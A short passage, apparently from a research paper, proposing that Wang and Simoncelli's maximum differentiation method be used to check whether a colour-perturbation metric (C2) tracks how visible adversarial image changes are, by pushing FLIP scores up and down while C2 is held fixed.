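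Wang and Simoncelli's maximum differentiation method (2008) searches directly for exploitable errors. For colour-based attacks, an evaluator could start from one perturbed image, hold its C2 constant, and change the perturbation to make the FLIP score as high as possible, then as low as possible. If people found one of the two resulting images much easier to tell from the original, C2 would not reflect a difference in visibility that an attack could use.
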